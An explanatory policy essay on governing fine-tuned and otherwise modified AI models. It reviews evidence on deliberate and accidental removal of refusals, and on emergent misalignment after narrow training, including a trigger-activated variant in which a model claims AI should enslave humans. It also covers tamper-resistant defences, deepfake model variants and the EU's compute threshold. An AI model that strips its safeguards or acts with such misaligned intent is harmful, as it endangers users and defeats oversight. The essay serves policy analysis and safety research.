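# Combining Rules, Liability and Guidance to Govern Modified AI Models

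## What it means to modify a model, and which instruments can reach the modifier

Artificial intelligence (AI) models are computer systems whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers, called weights or parameters. Developers set these numbers by training the model on large amounts of data, which costs so much for the most capable models that few organisations attempt it. Many more modify a finished model. For example, a health company might train it further on medical text, a software firm might connect it to a code editor, and a hobbyist might teach an image generator a new drawing style. Much of the practical value of AI comes from these modifications, because the organisation that trained the model rarely has the capacity or specialist knowledge to adapt it to every trade.

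The same work creates a problem for governments. So far they have concentrated on the organisations that do the original training, which is a reasonable place to start because these are few and well funded. But a model that refused to help with chemical weapons at release may stop refusing once somebody else has retrained it. Governments have four main instruments: legal rules for the people who change models, duties on the original developer, liability for harm, and voluntary guidance. Each has a gap that the others might fill, though they can also conflict.

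### What counts as a modification

The law and the research literature have no settled word for the person who changes someone else's model. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) uses "downstream developer" for anyone who fine-tunes or otherwise modifies another party's foundation model (a broadly trained model that people can adapt to many tasks). "Modifier" is a shorter name for the same actor, and "original developer" means the organisation that trained the model.

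Fine-tuning trains a finished model further, usually on a much smaller dataset, and changes its weights. Other modifications leave the weights alone. A modifier can surround the model with software, often called scaffolding, that lets it search the web, run code or work through a long task in steps. A modifier can also write standing instructions that the model receives before every conversation, or have the model produce fifty answers to the same question and use a second program to pick the best one. All of these modifications can make a model more capable, and some can get around its safeguards, which are the training, filters and access limits meant to stop it from helping to cause harm.

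Williams and colleagues' definition of a modifier excludes people who use a model as it is, such as someone who types a question into a chatbot. Prompting is hard to classify because a user's question and a company's ten pages of standing instructions are both text that goes into the model. One workable test is whether the change outlasts a single conversation and shapes what other people get from the model. But this test misses someone who fine-tunes a model for private use, so a law would need something firmer. Williams and colleagues keep their definition broad on purpose and expect lawmakers to narrow it with a trigger, a condition that brings a modifier within a rule, such as the amount of computing the modifier used.

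### From the original developer to the user

A model usually passes through several parties before it reaches users. The original developer buys computing power and data and trains the model. A host then makes it available, either as a download or as a service on the host's servers. The modifier changes the model and often gives the result to a distributor, such as an app store or a model-sharing site, where users find it.

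An organisation can have several roles in the AI supply chain at once. Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* that OpenAI is a research lab, a supplier of models to other firms and the operator of a chatbot. They used software to extract business relationships from more than 13,000 public documents dated between November 2022 and October 2026, and identified about 9,700 distinct actors. They describe the result as a network, since a company can be upstream of one partner and downstream of another. Their map is densest around the large model providers, where they began the search, and excludes private deals, so it probably covers small modifiers least.

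For regulation, the form of access matters more than the number of links. Anyone can download the trained parameters of an open-weight model, run them on their own machine and change them freely. The original developer can't see what people do with the copies or recall them. A hosted model stays on a company's servers, and modifiers can reach it only through the company's interface. The company can inspect the data a customer wants to use for fine-tuning, refuse the job, or close the account later. A third company can also host someone else's open-weight model, which gives the host these same powers over its customers even though the original developer has none. Various partial releases fall between open-weight and hosted models.

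### How many modified models there are

Williams and colleagues estimated that there were thousands of modifiers, based on a count of more than 900,000 models on Hugging Face, a widely used public site for sharing AI models, and on the 18,000 organisations using Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service in late 2023. The Hugging Face figure is now badly out of date, as the site's *Models* page listed 3,192,960 public models in late October 2026. According to AI World, the site took more than 1,000 days to collect its first million models and only 335 days to collect the second.

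Plenty of those are original models, or duplicates, or abandoned experiments. The best count of modified ones comes from Wei, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Disruptive Models in the Open-Source LLM Community*, who collected the records of all 2,556,240 models on the site on 3 February 2026 and found a usable record of descent for 750,495 of them, or about 29%. They then sorted the links by type:

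| Type of modification | What the modifier does | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Adapter | Trains a small add-on module and leaves the original weights frozen | 270,177 |
| Fine-tune | Updates the original weights with new data | 243,502 |
| Quantized version | Stores the weights at lower precision, so the model runs on cheaper hardware | 124,908 |
| Merge | Combines the weights of several models without further training | 14,455 |

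The types overlap, so adding the rows would count some models more than once. The true number of modified models is probably higher than 750,495, because the count depends on what uploaders chose to record and misses modified models that people keep private. But a quantized version is often just a more portable copy, and a regulator may not want to treat its maker as a modifier.

Growth has not slowed since. Qwen, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba, had 151,448 derivatives by the summer of 2026 and was gaining 180 to 210 a day, according to Hugging Face figures quoted by Constellation Research. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI* (2026) that the total had passed 170,000 by the end of November. Modifiers also build on each other's models. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre et al., 2025) found that 7% of downloads went to models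 that had been through two or more rounds of modification, so the person upstream of a modifier may well be another modifier.

Data on the number of modifiers are much poorer. Hugging Face (2026) reported 13 million users for 2025, but an unknown share of them only download models. It also reported that developers unaffiliated with a company or university, many of whom adapt and repackage other people's models, accounted for 39% of downloads in 2025, up from 17% before 2022. For hosted models, there is no good newer figure to replace the Azure one, which counted customers who could modify models, whether or not they did. One can also no longer infer the number of modifiers from the number of models, because software that identified itself as an AI agent created about one in seven new Hugging Face repositories (project folders) in September 2026, according to 凤凰网.

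Most of this output is rarely downloaded. The Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, in *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026), cites Hugging Face's finding that 85.6% of models had fewer than 200 downloads in their lifetime, while 1.5% of repositories drew 99.2% of all downloads. With 2.96 million models on the site at the time, that 1.5% is roughly 44,000 repositories, which would be difficult but not hopeless to monitor. Monitoring the popular ones makes sense for harms that grow with the number of users, but it doesn't help where one download by the wrong person is enough to cause harm. Popularity also doesn't indicate safety. Four of the thirty models on Hugging Face's trending list in late October had "uncensored" or a similar label in their names, and the page showed 2.18 million downloads for one of them, an image generator.

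### Who knows what, and who controls what

The original developer knows how it built the model, what data it used and what its safety tests found, while the modifier knows what the changed model is for and who will use it. Neither has all of this information, and Williams and colleagues describe the result as distributed responsibility. A modifier who only partly understands the original model may damage a safeguard without realising it was there, and the original developer can't predict every change that thousands of other people will make.

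A modifier's control over a model depends on access to its weights. A modifier who holds the weights can test the changed model thoroughly and repair it, so an open-weight release gives modifiers the means to prevent damage as well as to cause it. A modifier who fine-tuned a hosted model through an interface has fewer ways to look inside it or fix a fault, but the host can still step in.

Two invented cases show how much modifiers differ, and they will be useful for testing each instrument.

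In the medical case, a small company downloads an open-weight model and fine-tunes it on thousands of exchanges between doctors and patients so that it can answer questions on clinics' websites. The training improves the model's answers but also weakens its tendency to refuse dangerous requests. Nobody at the company notices, because they didn't mean to change the safeguards and so didn't retest them. The next section covers research on how often this happens. The company is easy to identify and locate, has some money, and doesn't want to hurt anyone.

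In the deepfake case, an anonymous person downloads an open-weight image model, modifies it to produce sexual images of real people without their consent, and posts the modified version under a pseudonym. The harm is intentional. Williams and colleagues report that modifications to image models such as Stable Diffusion have made more realistic deepfakes possible, although they could not establish whether the makers of the pornographic deepfakes in press reports had used modified models.

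### The four instruments

Direct rules are legal obligations or prohibitions that apply to the modifier. A law might require the medical company to test its changed model for new dangers and to report incidents. Such rules are hard to design and enforce because modifiers are numerous and varied. A duty strict enough to make a difference for the few risky modifiers also burdens many harmless ones, and authorities have no way to inspect modifiers they can't find.

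Upstream duties require the original developer to reduce the risk from changes others make later, for instance by building stronger safeguards or limiting what customers may fine-tune. They appeal to regulators because they involve only a handful of large companies. But those companies can't foresee every modification. Williams and colleagues also worry that the regulator may have no power to act against a modifier when the upstream precautions fail, and that developers may protect themselves by forbidding too much.

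Liability is the legal duty to compensate people after harm has occurred. It requires no list of forbidden modifications, and the prospect of paying gives a company like the medical firm a reason to take whatever precautions suit its product. It works only if the victim can identify the modifier, the modifier can pay, and evidence links the modification to the injury. The last condition may be hard to meet. Williams and colleagues found surprisingly few verifiable examples of harm from modified models, and they suspect this is partly because causation is hard to prove.

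Voluntary guidance covers recommended practices, codes and commitments that are not legally binding. It is quick to write and easy to revise. A single line, such as "retest the safeguards after any fine-tuning", might have been enough for the medical company, but guidance is useless against the deepfake maker, who can simply ignore it.

### When instruments help each other and when they collide

Williams and colleagues note that these approaches are compatible and may work best together, but that leaves open which ones to combine. The most developed general answer comes from environmental law, where Neil Gunningham and Darren Sinclair have worked on instrument mixes since the 1990s. Their 2017 chapter, *Smart regulation*, divides combinations of instruments into those that help in all circumstances, those that are counterproductive, and those whose effect depends on the context. They argue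 from selected examples and say that working through every combination would be impractical, so their scheme is better read as a set of questions to ask than as a set of findings.

Their example of a combination that always helps is a legal minimum plus a voluntary programme that aims higher. The US Environmental Protection Agency's 33/50 programme encouraged firms to cut their releases of toxic chemicals voluntarily while the existing legal limits stayed in force. Firms that joined did more than the law required, and firms that stayed out still had to meet the limits, so they could not take advantage of the volunteers' cuts to pollute more. The benefit depends on the voluntary target being stricter than the legal standard. If both demand the same thing, they duplicate each other at best. The benefit also depends on the kind of rule. A rule that sets a result to achieve leaves room to exceed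 it, but a rule that prescribes a particular technology leaves almost none, because a firm either has installed the equipment or hasn't.

A carbon tax and an order to install specific energy-saving equipment are a counterproductive combination. Suppose one factory can cut a tonne of emissions for €10 and another only for €50, and the tax is €30 a tonne. The first factory cuts its emissions and the second pays the tax, so the reduction is made where it is cheaper. If both must install the same equipment, the second factory spends €50 on a cut that might have cost €10 elsewhere, and the tax only raises revenue. *Designing Smart Regulation*, an earlier paper by Gunningham and Sinclair (1998), allows an exception for pollution with very local effects, such as farm chemicals running into a particular river. A minimum standard can be worth the lost efficiency in such cases, because people downstream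 gain nothing from a cheaper cut somewhere else.

This matters for AI because Gunningham and Sinclair class legal liability as an economic instrument, alongside taxes. Like a tax, liability lets the firm choose its own precautions, and a detailed rule removes part of that choice. It is less clear whether this conflict is serious for modified models, because the tax example assumes that every factory receives a bill, and an anonymous modifier would not receive one.

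The 1998 paper gives voluntary action by individual firms and self-regulation by an industry association as an example of a combination that depends on context. The two overlap so much that there is no general reason to combine them or to avoid combining them. Another policy is often the deciding factor. Australia made voluntary agreements with industry to reduce greenhouse gases while it subsidised diesel fuel through the tax system, and the subsidy undercut the agreements. In such cases, Gunningham and Sinclair advise removing the perverse incentive before blaming the combination.

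From this they draw a principle of parsimony, which is to use the fewest instruments that achieve the result and to prefer less intrusive ones where those work. They argue against using every available instrument because firms can absorb only so many requirements, public money is limited, and some instruments will conflict. Sometimes one is enough, as with a ban on making a highly toxic substance. They would often hold stricter measures in reserve until milder ones fail, but not where the damage could be catastrophic or irreversible.

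The theory is harder to apply to AI modifiers than to factories, because environmental regulators mostly know where the factories are, while modifiers are harder to locate. For industries with too many small players for a government to identify them all, Gunningham and Sinclair look for third parties on whom those players depend. Their best example is oil tankers. Fines for deliberate spills achieved almost nothing, because hardly anyone could catch a ship in the act. A later requirement to fit separate ballast tanks worked very well, because shipowners can't operate without builders, insurers and the societies that certify ships, all of which went along with the rule. Hosts and model-sharing sites have roughly the same position in the AI supply chain. They can't stop someone who already has the weights on a laptop, but a deepfake maker who wants an audience has to post the adapted model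 somewhere.

Applying parsimony also leads to different instruments in the two cases. For the medical company, guidance and the prospect of a lawsuit may be enough, and adding a licensing scheme could cost more than it saves. The deepfake maker will ignore the guidance and expects never to be sued. The remaining instruments are a prohibition, which the police can enforce when they find someone, and any measures the original developer and the host took beforehand.

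## What modification does to a model's safeguards and abilities

The medical company weakened its model's safeguards by accident, while the deepfake maker set out to build a harmful tool. Researchers have measured both kinds of change since 2023. They have also found that fine-tuning on a narrow task can alter a model's behaviour in unrelated areas, and that modification can give a model abilities it lacked at release. The evidence is strongest for lost safeguards and weakest for the harm that modified models have done to people.

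### Removing safeguards on purpose

Developers train a language model to refuse certain requests, and they also filter its inputs and outputs. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can leave the filters off, so protection depends on the refusals, which are easy to remove. OpenAI tested this on its open-weight model gpt-oss before releasing it in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI cut the model's refusal rate on unsafe requests to nearly 0% while preserving its scores on benchmarks (standard tests of ability).

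People outside the large laboratories can also weaken a model's safeguards. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* cites a case in which modification costing less than $200 cut the refusal rate of a 70-billion-parameter open-weight model to about 1%. The article mainly reports on a 2026 pilot in which the organisation Tech Against Terrorism graded nearly 2,500 responses from 27 models to requests for help with terrorism. The two models whose safeguards had been deliberately removed complied with 89% and 100% of the requests.

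Two models are a small sample, and a model that complies with a request may still answer it incorrectly. Models can also perform worse after losing their safeguards. The other models were not very safe either. Across all 27, only 57% of responses were full refusals, and in another 15% the model warned that the request was dangerous but answered anyway.

Safeguards are harder, but not impossible, to remove when the developer hosts the model. Williams and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers used OpenAI's own fine-tuning service to make GPT-4 follow harmful instructions, and the company's checks didn't catch them. OpenAI could at least shut such a model down. But taking an open-weight model off a popular site deters only casual users and doesn't stop a determined person from finding a copy elsewhere, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence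 by more than 100 experts (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026).

Most people who want a model without safeguards can download one that someone else has already modified. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) found 12,360 Hugging Face repositories linked to safeguard removal. Of these, 3,471 held original modified models, 8,164 held compressed versions, and the rest held merged models or harmful training datasets. A regulator or host that removes an original may therefore leave several copies in circulation. The paper also found 1,643 applications on GitHub, a site for sharing software, that used or recommended such models.

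Other counts differ because they use different methods. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) counted 11,598 uncensored models among more than 700,000 examined, with monthly additions rising from 42 in April 2023 to 872 in March 2025. Hugging Face had flagged only 16.5% of the uncensored models under its content policy. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, gives a lower figure of more than 6,500 for July 2026, but this covers only models with tags that advertise the missing safeguards, so it probably doesn't mean that the number has fallen.

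### Weakening safeguards by accident

The medical company's problem first attracted wide attention in 2023, when Qi and colleagues fine-tuned both open-weight and hosted models on harmless, commonly used datasets. Williams and colleagues report that this weakened the models' safeguards. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) cites five studies that found such damage from ordinary training data.

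Fine-tuning can undo a safeguard even when the new data are unrelated to the topic the safeguard covers. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained their own 6.9-billion-parameter models and applied circuit breaking, a form of additional training that scrambles a model's internal processing of a dangerous topic, in this case biology relevant to weapons. They then fine-tuned the models on Wikipedia text with no particular connection to that topic, and the suppressed knowledge quickly came back.

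Several explanations may each be partly right. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* summarises research suggesting that safety training mainly affects the first few words of an answer and a small share of the model's parameters, so training for another purpose can easily disturb it. Models may also drift back towards what they learned from their much larger original dataset. According to *Safety Offset Learning* (2026), He and colleagues showed in 2024 that some harmless examples weaken a model's safeguards because the model represents them internally much as it represents harmful ones. Someone at the medical company reading the doctors' answers would have no obvious way to spot such examples.

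These experiments show that the effect is easy to produce, but they don't measure how many modified models in commercial use have it. That would require comparing a large sample of those models with the originals. For now, the medical company has good reason to test its model after fine-tuning, even if its data look harmless.

### Broad changes after narrow training

Such a test would need to cover more than refusals. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw and no warning about it. As they expected, the resulting model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. But it also gave disturbing answers to questions unrelated to programming. For example, it claimed that AI should enslave humans, and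 it suggested hiring a killer to a user who was tired of her husband.

On a selected set of questions, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, compared with 0% for the original GPT-4o. The rate rose to about 50% with the newer GPT-4.1, while weaker models hardly showed the effect, which Betley and colleagues call emergent misalignment.

Control experiments by Betley and colleagues help narrow down the cause. Models trained on secure code didn't change in this way, and neither did models trained on the same flawed code when the user had asked for it, say for a class on computer security. The researchers therefore suspect that the apparent intention behind the answers matters, not just their content. A model that learns to add flaws to users' code without telling them may be learning something more general about how to treat people.

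They also compared these models with others trained to stop refusing. The others complied with harmful requests but didn't show the broad change, whereas the models trained on flawed code usually still refused explicit harmful requests. A company that checked only for refusals could therefore miss the problem. In one variant, the bad behaviour appeared only when the user's message contained a particular trigger, which would make it even harder to find.

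This kind of misalignment is probably a much smaller danger for the medical company than the ordinary loss of refusals, because its data come from real doctors, most of whom presumably gave sensible answers. Betley and colleagues cite a separate experiment in which training on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless sports advice produced misalignment rates of up to 40%, but the people who built those datasets made them bad on purpose.

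### Adding abilities

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) is the standard early work on added abilities. To compare improvements on very different tests, it converts each one into a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. Suppose a model trained with an amount of computing C scores 60% on a test, and an enhancement raises its score to 70%. If an unenhanced model would need 5C of training to score 70%, the compute-equivalent gain is 5C divided by C, or 5.

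They often had to settle for a lower bound. Toolformer, for instance, is a 6.7-billion-parameter model that researchers fine-tuned to use tools such as a calculator and a search engine. It beat GPT-3 on several tests, and GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much computing to train, so the gain on those tests was more than 20. Most of the enhancements that Davidson and colleagues studied were worth more than a fivefold increase in training compute. The following examples show the range of costs:

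| Enhancement | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of original training | Cost of running the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning to use several tools (Toolformer) | More than 20 on factual, maths and date questions | About 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Fine-tuning to use a web browser (WebGPT) | More than 13 on a question-answering test | About 0.01% | Unchanged |
| Asking the model to reason step by step | More than 9 on many tests | None | 10 times higher |
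| Picking the best of 100 solutions with a second model | More than 26 on a maths test | About 0.05% | 200 times higher |
| Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned science data | About 5 on science tests, more than 67 on maths tests | About 10% | Unchanged |

Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate of $50 million for the computing used to train GPT-4, so 1% would have been $500,000 and 0.01% would have been $5,000, excluding labour.

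They based these numbers on results from other people's papers, ran no experiments of their own, and said they had little confidence in any single estimate. A gain of 20 on a maths test doesn't make a model as useful overall as one with 20 times the training, because most enhancements help only with certain tasks.

The figures are now mostly of historical interest because original developers have taken over much of this work. Bengio and colleagues report that a growing share of progress comes from techniques developers apply after initial training. A modifier who starts with a recent model may therefore find that it already has the easy improvements.

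OpenAI's test of gpt-oss gives some support to this view. Wallace and colleagues went beyond removing refusals and tried to make the model as dangerous as they could in biology and cybersecurity. They used OpenAI's most effective training methods to simulate an attacker who had technical skill, good training infrastructure and millions of dollars to spend on computing, but who could not build such a model from scratch.

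In biology, the model improved substantially on many tests, although it was still worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. Most of the improvement came from the loss of refusals and from better use of a web browser. The model scored one point higher than o3, an earlier hosted OpenAI model, on one of OpenAI's internal biology tests and lower on the others. On tests by SecureBio, a non-profit that evaluates biological risks, it scored about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1, a Chinese open-weight model, with web access.

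After the cybersecurity training, scores on professional-level hacking puzzles rose slightly, but by no more than chance could explain. In simulated computer networks, every model failed every task unless it received hints. The failures mostly came from poor time management and clumsy use of tools, which the training didn't fix.

According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's internal safety group concluded that the modified model did not reach OpenAI's "High" risk level in either field. In biology, that level means giving novices meaningful help to create known biological threats. OpenAI wanted to release the model, so it had an interest in this conclusion. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data were limited and their software tools simple, so an attacker with better data and tools might get further.

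The result also applies to a model from August 2025, and models have improved a lot since. Moonshot, a Chinese company, published the weights of Kimi K3 in July 2026. The Combating Terrorism Center article describes a joint British and American government evaluation in which the hosted version of K3 reached step 17 of a 32-step simulated cyberattack on average, while the most capable American systems averaged 28.5. K3's safeguards didn't stop it from trying to develop ways of exploiting software flaws. The tests were different, so these scores aren't directly comparable with those of gpt-oss, but a modifier who starts with K3 clearly has much less to add than one who starts with gpt-oss.

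### Safeguards that survive modification

Developers can try to build safeguards that modifiers can't easily undo, for example by training a model further to resist tampering. According to *TamperBench* (2026), a toolkit for testing such defences, inventors often report that their defence withstands thousands or tens of thousands of steps of hostile fine-tuning, where a step is one update of the model's weights. When other researchers attack the same kinds of defence, the best last only several hundred steps. The defences in TamperBench's own tests largely failed.

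O'Brien and colleagues tried to keep the dangerous knowledge out of the model by filtering its training data. They flagged documents with at least two words from a list of suspicious biological terms. In their strictest version, they deleted every flagged document, or between 8% and 9% of all documents. In a milder version, a second program read some of the flagged documents and put back the harmless ones. This program used less than 1% of the computing needed for training.

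They then attacked the filtered models with up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens (word fragments) of text about the missing subject. The models still showed little knowledge of it. Filtering withstood more than ten times as much hostile training as safeguards added after a model's initial training, and it caused no visible loss of unrelated abilities. Harmless fine-tuning didn't restore the knowledge either, so the medical company's mistake would not remove this kind of safeguard.

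Filtering has an important gap, though, because a filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone gives it, for instance through a search tool. Circuit breaking helped with this, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the information. The models were also small, and the tests used multiple-choice and similar questions about biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself.

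OpenAI roughly halved the amount of some biological data in gpt-oss's training, yet the model did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a comparable OpenAI model without that reduction. I don't think this is strong evidence against filtering, because OpenAI reduced the data rather than removing it, and a model can learn a fact from the half that remains.

Filtering is also poorly suited to the deepfake case, because the deepfake maker supplies the victim's photographs and the original developer cannot filter out data that a modifier adds later.

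### Evidence of actual harm

The evidence of harm is nevertheless strongest for deepfakes. In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) studied Civitai, a popular site for sharing image models, where uploaders can tag a model "Celebrity" if it depicts a real person. By December 2024, the site had 34,439 models with this tag, which people had downloaded 14.9 million times since November 2022. Hawkins and colleagues also manually examined variants of two popular image models on Civitai and Hugging Face. Of the 2,083 variants that depicted identifiable people, 96% targeted women. At least one person depicted by a model tagged "Celebrity" on Civitai had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

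Making such a variant takes as few as 20 photographs and about 15 minutes on a good consumer computer. Uploads jumped in August 2024, when a better open-weight image model called Flux came out, and reached almost 2,400 in December. A few people do much of the uploading. Of the 2,804 users who had uploaded at least one of these models, one had uploaded 975.

These are counts of models. Nobody can count the images people made with them, because the models run on private computers, and we don't know how many of those images were sexual. Uploaders tagged 14.5% of the models "sexy" and only 0.2% "nude", but Civitai bans sexual depictions of real people, which gives uploaders a reason to avoid explicit tags. The figures are also two years old.

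Even so, they complicate the finding by Williams and colleagues that there were few verifiable cases of harm from modified models. A variant trained to reproduce one woman's face without her consent is the product of a modification, so there is little doubt that the modifier helped make the tool. It is still hard to connect a particular image to a particular variant.

For other kinds of harm, their finding still holds. Tech Against Terrorism has recorded more than 30 real plots or attacks in which AI gave practical help, linked to more than 70 deaths, but its count doesn't separate modified models from unmodified ones. The Belfer Center's 2026 paper *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* treats a major AI-enabled cyber, biological or chemical attack as yet to happen.

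The lack of cases is weak evidence that modified models are harmless, because investigators would struggle to tell that a modified model was involved. A model run on a private computer leaves no records with any company. Even a service that advertises its lack of safeguards may not use a modified model. In *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims*, Todd describes Kriminal.ai, a chatbot that its operators sold to criminals as having no filters. Security researchers found that it was reselling access to Grok, an ordinary hosted model, with the safeguards bypassed.

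Bengio and colleagues describe research that may eventually help, on marking a model's weights and on working out which original a modified model came from, but making the marks survive further modification remains an unsolved problem. Identifying the model also wouldn't settle who caused the harm. In the Tech Against Terrorism pilot, about a third of responses gave real assistance beyond what a search engine would, yet only two of the 27 models had been deliberately stripped of their safeguards, so a defendant could plausibly argue that the original would have given the attacker the same answer.

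### Why cost is a poor guide to danger

The experiments offer little support for regulators using the amount of computing that went into a modification to identify the risky ones. The most expensive enhancement in the table above taught a model science and mathematics, and OpenAI's cybersecurity training barely changed the scores despite assuming a budget in the millions. Yet a deepfake variant takes 15 minutes to make, and removing nearly all of a large model's refusals can cost less than $200. The danger depends much more on what the original model can already do and on whether the change disables its safeguards.

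Cost limits who can make a change, so a legal threshold based on computing power would at least identify modifiers with money and staff, but it would miss both the medical company and the deepfake maker. A regulator would learn more from tests run on the model after the change, provided that the tests measure more than refusals and that someone can get the modifier to run them.

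## Direct rules on those who modify models

A law that covers people who modify models must define whom it applies to and what they must do. Deciding whom it applies to is harder. Most of the fine-tuned models on Hugging Face are probably harmless, so a legislature that wants to regulate only the few dangerous ones needs a criterion that identifies them. The European Union (EU) uses computing power, which looks unpromising because some of the most harmful changes are among those that need the least of it.

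Williams and colleagues would ideally regulate a modifier only when two conditions are met. First, the modifier has made, or is likely enough to have made, a change that raises risk to an unacceptable level. Second, a duty on the modifier would reduce that risk by more than duties on the original developer already do. Officials can't observe either condition directly, so every real law relies on a proxy.

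### Choosing a trigger

Williams and colleagues want a trigger that tracks risk, is easy to measure, is hard to game and doesn't cover too many people. The table applies these tests to eight candidate triggers, using their analysis where they gave one.

| Trigger | Tracks risk? | Easy to measure? | Hard to game? | Avoids covering too many? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing used for the change | Poorly | Mostly | No | Yes, if the threshold is high |
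| Cost of the change | Poorly | Mostly | No | Yes, if the threshold is high |
| Size of the firm | Poorly | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Type of data | Well, for some dangers | No | Partly | Depends on the definition |
| Changed safeguards | Fairly well | Yes, if the change is deliberate | Partly | Only if accidents don't count |
| Measured ability | Well | Only after the change | Partly | Yes |
| Knowledge of the risk | Well | No | No | Yes |
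| Prohibited purpose | Very well, for the harm in question | Yes, if the maker advertises it | Partly | Yes |

Compute and cost thresholds have similar merits. A modifier can usually calculate both figures from hardware logs and rental bills, and a high threshold exempts almost every small business. But a high threshold misses safeguard removal that takes little compute or money, and someone with a large project can stay just below it. Firm size is easier to check but even less informative, since the deepfake maker has no employees.

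A trigger based on the fine-tuning data would target the danger more directly. For example, a law could cover anyone who fine-tunes a model on material about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Williams and colleagues doubt that a regulator could separate such material from ordinary biology. The trigger would also miss fine-tuning on harmless data that happens to undo a safeguard.

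Changed safeguards are a better sign, at least for deliberate misuse, because people who remove refusals on purpose often advertise it in the model's name. But if harmless training data can weaken refusals by accident, a law that counts every weakening could cover a large share of the people who fine-tune models, and most of them wouldn't know it. A yes-or-no criterion also treats a slight change the same as a complete removal.

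Measured ability is the most direct trigger. The regulator would ask whether the modified model can do something dangerous that the original couldn't, or whether the safety argument for the original still holds. But the modifier can't know the answer until they have changed and tested the model, so they have to pay for tests to find out whether the law applies. Tests that measure only refusals can also miss broader misalignment.

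Knowledge of the risk is a more general criterion. A rule could apply, for example, when "the modifier has reason to believe that the change creates an unacceptable risk". Williams and colleagues point out that such wording needs fewer updates as techniques change, but leaves people less sure whether the law covers them. It can also reward ignorance, because a company that never tests its model has less reason to believe that a change is risky, unless the law also counts what the company should have known.

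Some triggers would change the behaviour of people other than the modifier. If a law covered only those who modify models whose developers permit extensive changes, developers might forbid such changes. If the law covered only modifiers who hold the weights, it would reach the people best able to repair a model, but open-weight developers could reasonably complain that this was unfair.

### The EU's one-third rule

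The EU's AI Act places duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model, one that can competently perform a wide range of tasks. The provider is normally the company that developed the model and put it on the market. Lawmakers recognised that others might turn such a model into a new one, but they did not specify who must comply afterwards (Orrick, *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs*, 2025).

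The European Commission filled the gap in July 2025 with its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models*. Under the guidelines, a modifier becomes the provider of the modified model only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale risk from the most capable models. The main indicator is whether the modifier used more than a third of the original model's training compute.

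A common approximation gives the compute used in training:

**compute in FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens**

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation. For each parameter and each token, the computer needs about two operations to run the model forwards and about four more to work out how to adjust it. A model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training data therefore took:

6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP

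One third of that is 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP. Suppose the medical company fine-tunes this model on 100 million tokens of conversations between doctors and patients:

6 × (70 × 10^9) × (1 × 10^8) = 4.2 × 10^19 FLOP

This is 50,000 times less than the trigger. The number of parameters appears in both calculations and cancels out, so for ordinary fine-tuning the rule amounts to limiting the fine-tuning data to one third of the size of the original training data. The company would need to fine-tune on 5 trillion tokens to cross that limit. None of the enhancements whose compute Davidson and colleagues estimated would have come close, as even the most compute-intensive used about 10% of the original training compute.

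If modifiers can't reasonably be expected to know how much compute the original model took and can't estimate it, the Commission substitutes a fixed threshold. This is one third of 10^25 FLOP (about 3.3 × 10^24) for a model with systemic risk, and one third of 10^23 FLOP (about 3.3 × 10^22) for other general-purpose models. The second threshold would lower the medical company's trigger by a factor of 63, to about 79 billion tokens, which is still nearly 800 times the data the company used.

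The rule applies only to modifiers. According to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), further training by the original provider is part of the same model's lifecycle and never creates a new model. For fine-tuning through a hosted service, the Commission decides case by case who modified the model, and control of the weights may be an important factor. A customer who only uploads data to OpenAI's servers may therefore not count as the modifier.

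Modifiers who cross the threshold have fairly light duties if the model has no systemic risk. They need only describe the change in the technical documentation and cover the new data in the copyright policy and public summary of training content. Modifiers outside the EU must also appoint a representative there. Those who release the modified model under a free and open-source licence, publish its weights and don't charge for it are exempt from the documentation and the representative, but still need the copyright policy and the summary.

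The duties are much heavier if the original model had systemic risk. The Commission then presumes that the modified model also has systemic risk, so the modifier must notify the Commission, evaluate the model, protect it against cyberattacks, reduce its risks and report serious incidents. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026) in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

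### Why the Commission set the threshold so high

The Commission thinks only some modifications should create a new provider, an idea it borrows from EU product law, where only an important change turns an old product into a new one. It expects a change that uses a third of the original model's compute to be significant. Such a change probably also involves a lot of new data, which makes the copyright duties relevant. If the original model has systemic risk, the Commission doubts that its developer could have foreseen the effect of such a large modification.

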